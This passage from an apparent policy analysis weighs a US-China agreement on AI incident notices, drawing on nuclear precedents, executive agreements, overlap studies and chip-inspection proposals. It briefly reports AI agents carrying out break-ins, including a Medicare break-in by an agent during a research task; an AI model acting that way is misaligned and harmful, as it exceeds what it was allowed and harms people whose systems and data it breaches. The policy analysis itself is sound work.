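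When they signed the convention, China and the US both declared that they would not accept compulsory arbitration or the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over disputes about it. Both later ratified the convention, so they have a binding duty to notify other countries of accidents, but no judge can enforce it. The same compromise seems realistic for an AI agreement.

The analogy is weaker on detection. Radiation crosses borders and any country with the right instruments can measure it, whereas a break-in may leave traces on only one server, and the intruder can delete them. Nuclear plants are also few, large and licensed, and their regulators usually know far more about what happens inside them than American officials know about what happens inside an AI company.

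Al-Sayed makes this last point about another nuclear precedent, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. The centers exchange short messages in a fixed format, day and night, about each government's compliance with arms control agreements. Each government knows the facts because it is reporting its own actions. With AI, private companies hold the facts, and some of this year's break-ins became public only because companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that a similar AI channel would be pointless unless governments regulated those companies.

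This is slightly overstated, since a government could still pass on what companies voluntarily tell it, and could answer if asked whether it was behind an incident. But the US could not promise that it would know about most incidents, so China could infer very little from the absence of a US report.

### What an American president can promise

An executive order could support about half of the draft clause. A president can order officials to staff a contact point, answer questions, send notices and protect what they receive, because these steps concern the government's own conduct. No current order requires these steps, but one would be easy to write. Order 14409 could also support an exchange of general test methods, since it already requires agencies to develop them.

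The duty on companies in paragraph 2 needs a statute. Congress could pass a new one, or a president could use an existing one, as Biden did when he used the Defense Production Act to demand reports from developers. A similar order could cover incidents if the courts accepted that use of the act. It would bind companies, but the next president could revoke it immediately.

The international promise itself can be firmer than an executive order. Presidents often make binding agreements with other countries without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. These "executive agreements" don't lapse when a president leaves office, although a successor can withdraw. A withdrawal clause gives the other government time to prepare, which an executive order doesn't. For example, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, founded by the US and the Soviet Union, have outlasted the Soviet Union.

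Even a treaty with Senate approval can end quickly. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The first Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020, and the US left six months later. So an order and a treaty differ in durability only by degree. Chinese and EU rules can change too. The CAC and its partner ministries can rewrite their AI rules without a vote in the legislature, and in 2026 the EU postponed duties it had already passed into law.

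A foreign government could sensibly accept an American promise about what federal officials will do, if an executive agreement with a year's notice backs it. But it should not give up anything valuable for a promise about what American companies will do until Congress has passed a law. An agreement could therefore have two stages. The contact points would open at once, and the company reports would start when each country has a law that requires them.

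### Do similar texts mean that governments agree?

Scholars and officials disagree about how useful this common ground is. Siddiqui and colleagues, who are among the optimists, read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages, including company papers, and sorted 430 quotations by risk and method of governance. Two of them then graded each overlap as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. They found less agreement on how to govern those risks, with only weak overlap on information disclosure, liability and controls on inputs such as data.

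One argument for starting from such overlaps is that cooperation between rivals usually begins with long conversations about shared interests. The US and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear explosions while disagreeing about almost everything else. A list of concerns that two rival governments have both already expressed gives their diplomats a place to start.

The weakness of this approach is that the texts change quickly. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's Order 14110, which Trump revoked before the paper was published. The paper's summary of overlaps doesn't include incident reporting, the subject that Trump and Xi chose in September 2026. But the overlap on weapons and cyberattacks has survived the change of president and grown on the Chinese side, so shared worries seem to last longer than the documents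 that express them.

Sceptics reply that governments with opposed political systems can use the same words to mean different things. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls the EU, US and Chinese frameworks "fundamentally incompatible". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that China considers AI a risk to the security of its regime and ruling party as well as to international security. If the US and China promised to "prevent the misuse of AI", Chinese officials could count a dissident's satirical video as misuse and ask the US to help find its maker.

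This is a good reason to avoid broad promises. Jiang has the same worry about "meaningful human control" of weapons and wants a shared definition so that the two militaries can't use one phrase for different degrees of automation. The argument is weaker against narrow duties, because a break-in at a power company is the same event under either political system. The Soviet Union, China and the US all signed the 1986 convention. Kurtz and Krawiecka are also mainly concerned with companies that must follow all three sets of rules at once. A company can face impossible conflicts between two legal systems even if the governments agree on one clause.

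Others believe that governments should stop comparing texts and verify computing power. The campaign group MIRI wants an international treaty that restricts AI training and monitors the chips it requires. This has a practical appeal, because large training runs are hard to hide. Heron took about 4.1 × 10^25 operations to train. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. With 10,000 of these chips, the training would take

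4.1 × 10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 10^7 seconds,

or about four months. Inspectors would be looking for a large building with a heavy electricity supply, and they could count its chips without reading a line of code. A promise backed by inspections would also be worth more to a distrustful government than any number of matching laws.

However, Bucknall and colleagues say the methods for verifying computing power are still at an early stage. Chips would need protection against tampering, and inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security systems. A rival that helped design the verification technology might hide a backdoor in it and then fake compliance. Domestic rules also provide little basis for an agreement on computing power. The EU still uses a compute threshold for its strictest rules, but the US dropped its own in January 2025, and none of the Chinese rules on generative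 AI has one.

Whether an agreement needs verification also depends on what it restricts. If two governments promised to stop training models above a certain size, each would want proof that the other had stopped, because one that cheated could gain a decisive lead. The US-China channel restricts nothing. Lonergan classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. Counting chips wouldn't have revealed the Medicare break-in, which an already trained agent carried out while working on a research task. Advocates of chip inspections are mostly trying to solve a different problem from advocates of incident notices.

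The last group fears that cooperation helps a rival. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. For a similar reason, Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails. Sharing safety research could also help a rival, because some of it makes models more useful. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them better behaved and much easier to sell. An American expert who explained how to test for hacking skills might also show Chinese developers which skills to improve.

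These fears are reasonable for joint testing, but they apply less to some other kinds of sharing. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks made an accidental war less likely and revealed little about the weapons, so the US was safer if its enemy had them. An incident notice is similar, provided it leaves out the details of how the model got in. But the victim may need those details to close the gap, so officials would have to decide case by case how much to tell.

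Chinese officials, for their part, argue that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and American chip restrictions give them grounds for suspicion. So they are likely to be wary of any agreement that lets American inspectors count China's chips while the US decides how many China may buy. A duty to report break-ins would at least apply to both countries. For now, it would probably produce more American notices than Chinese ones, because most known incidents involve American models.
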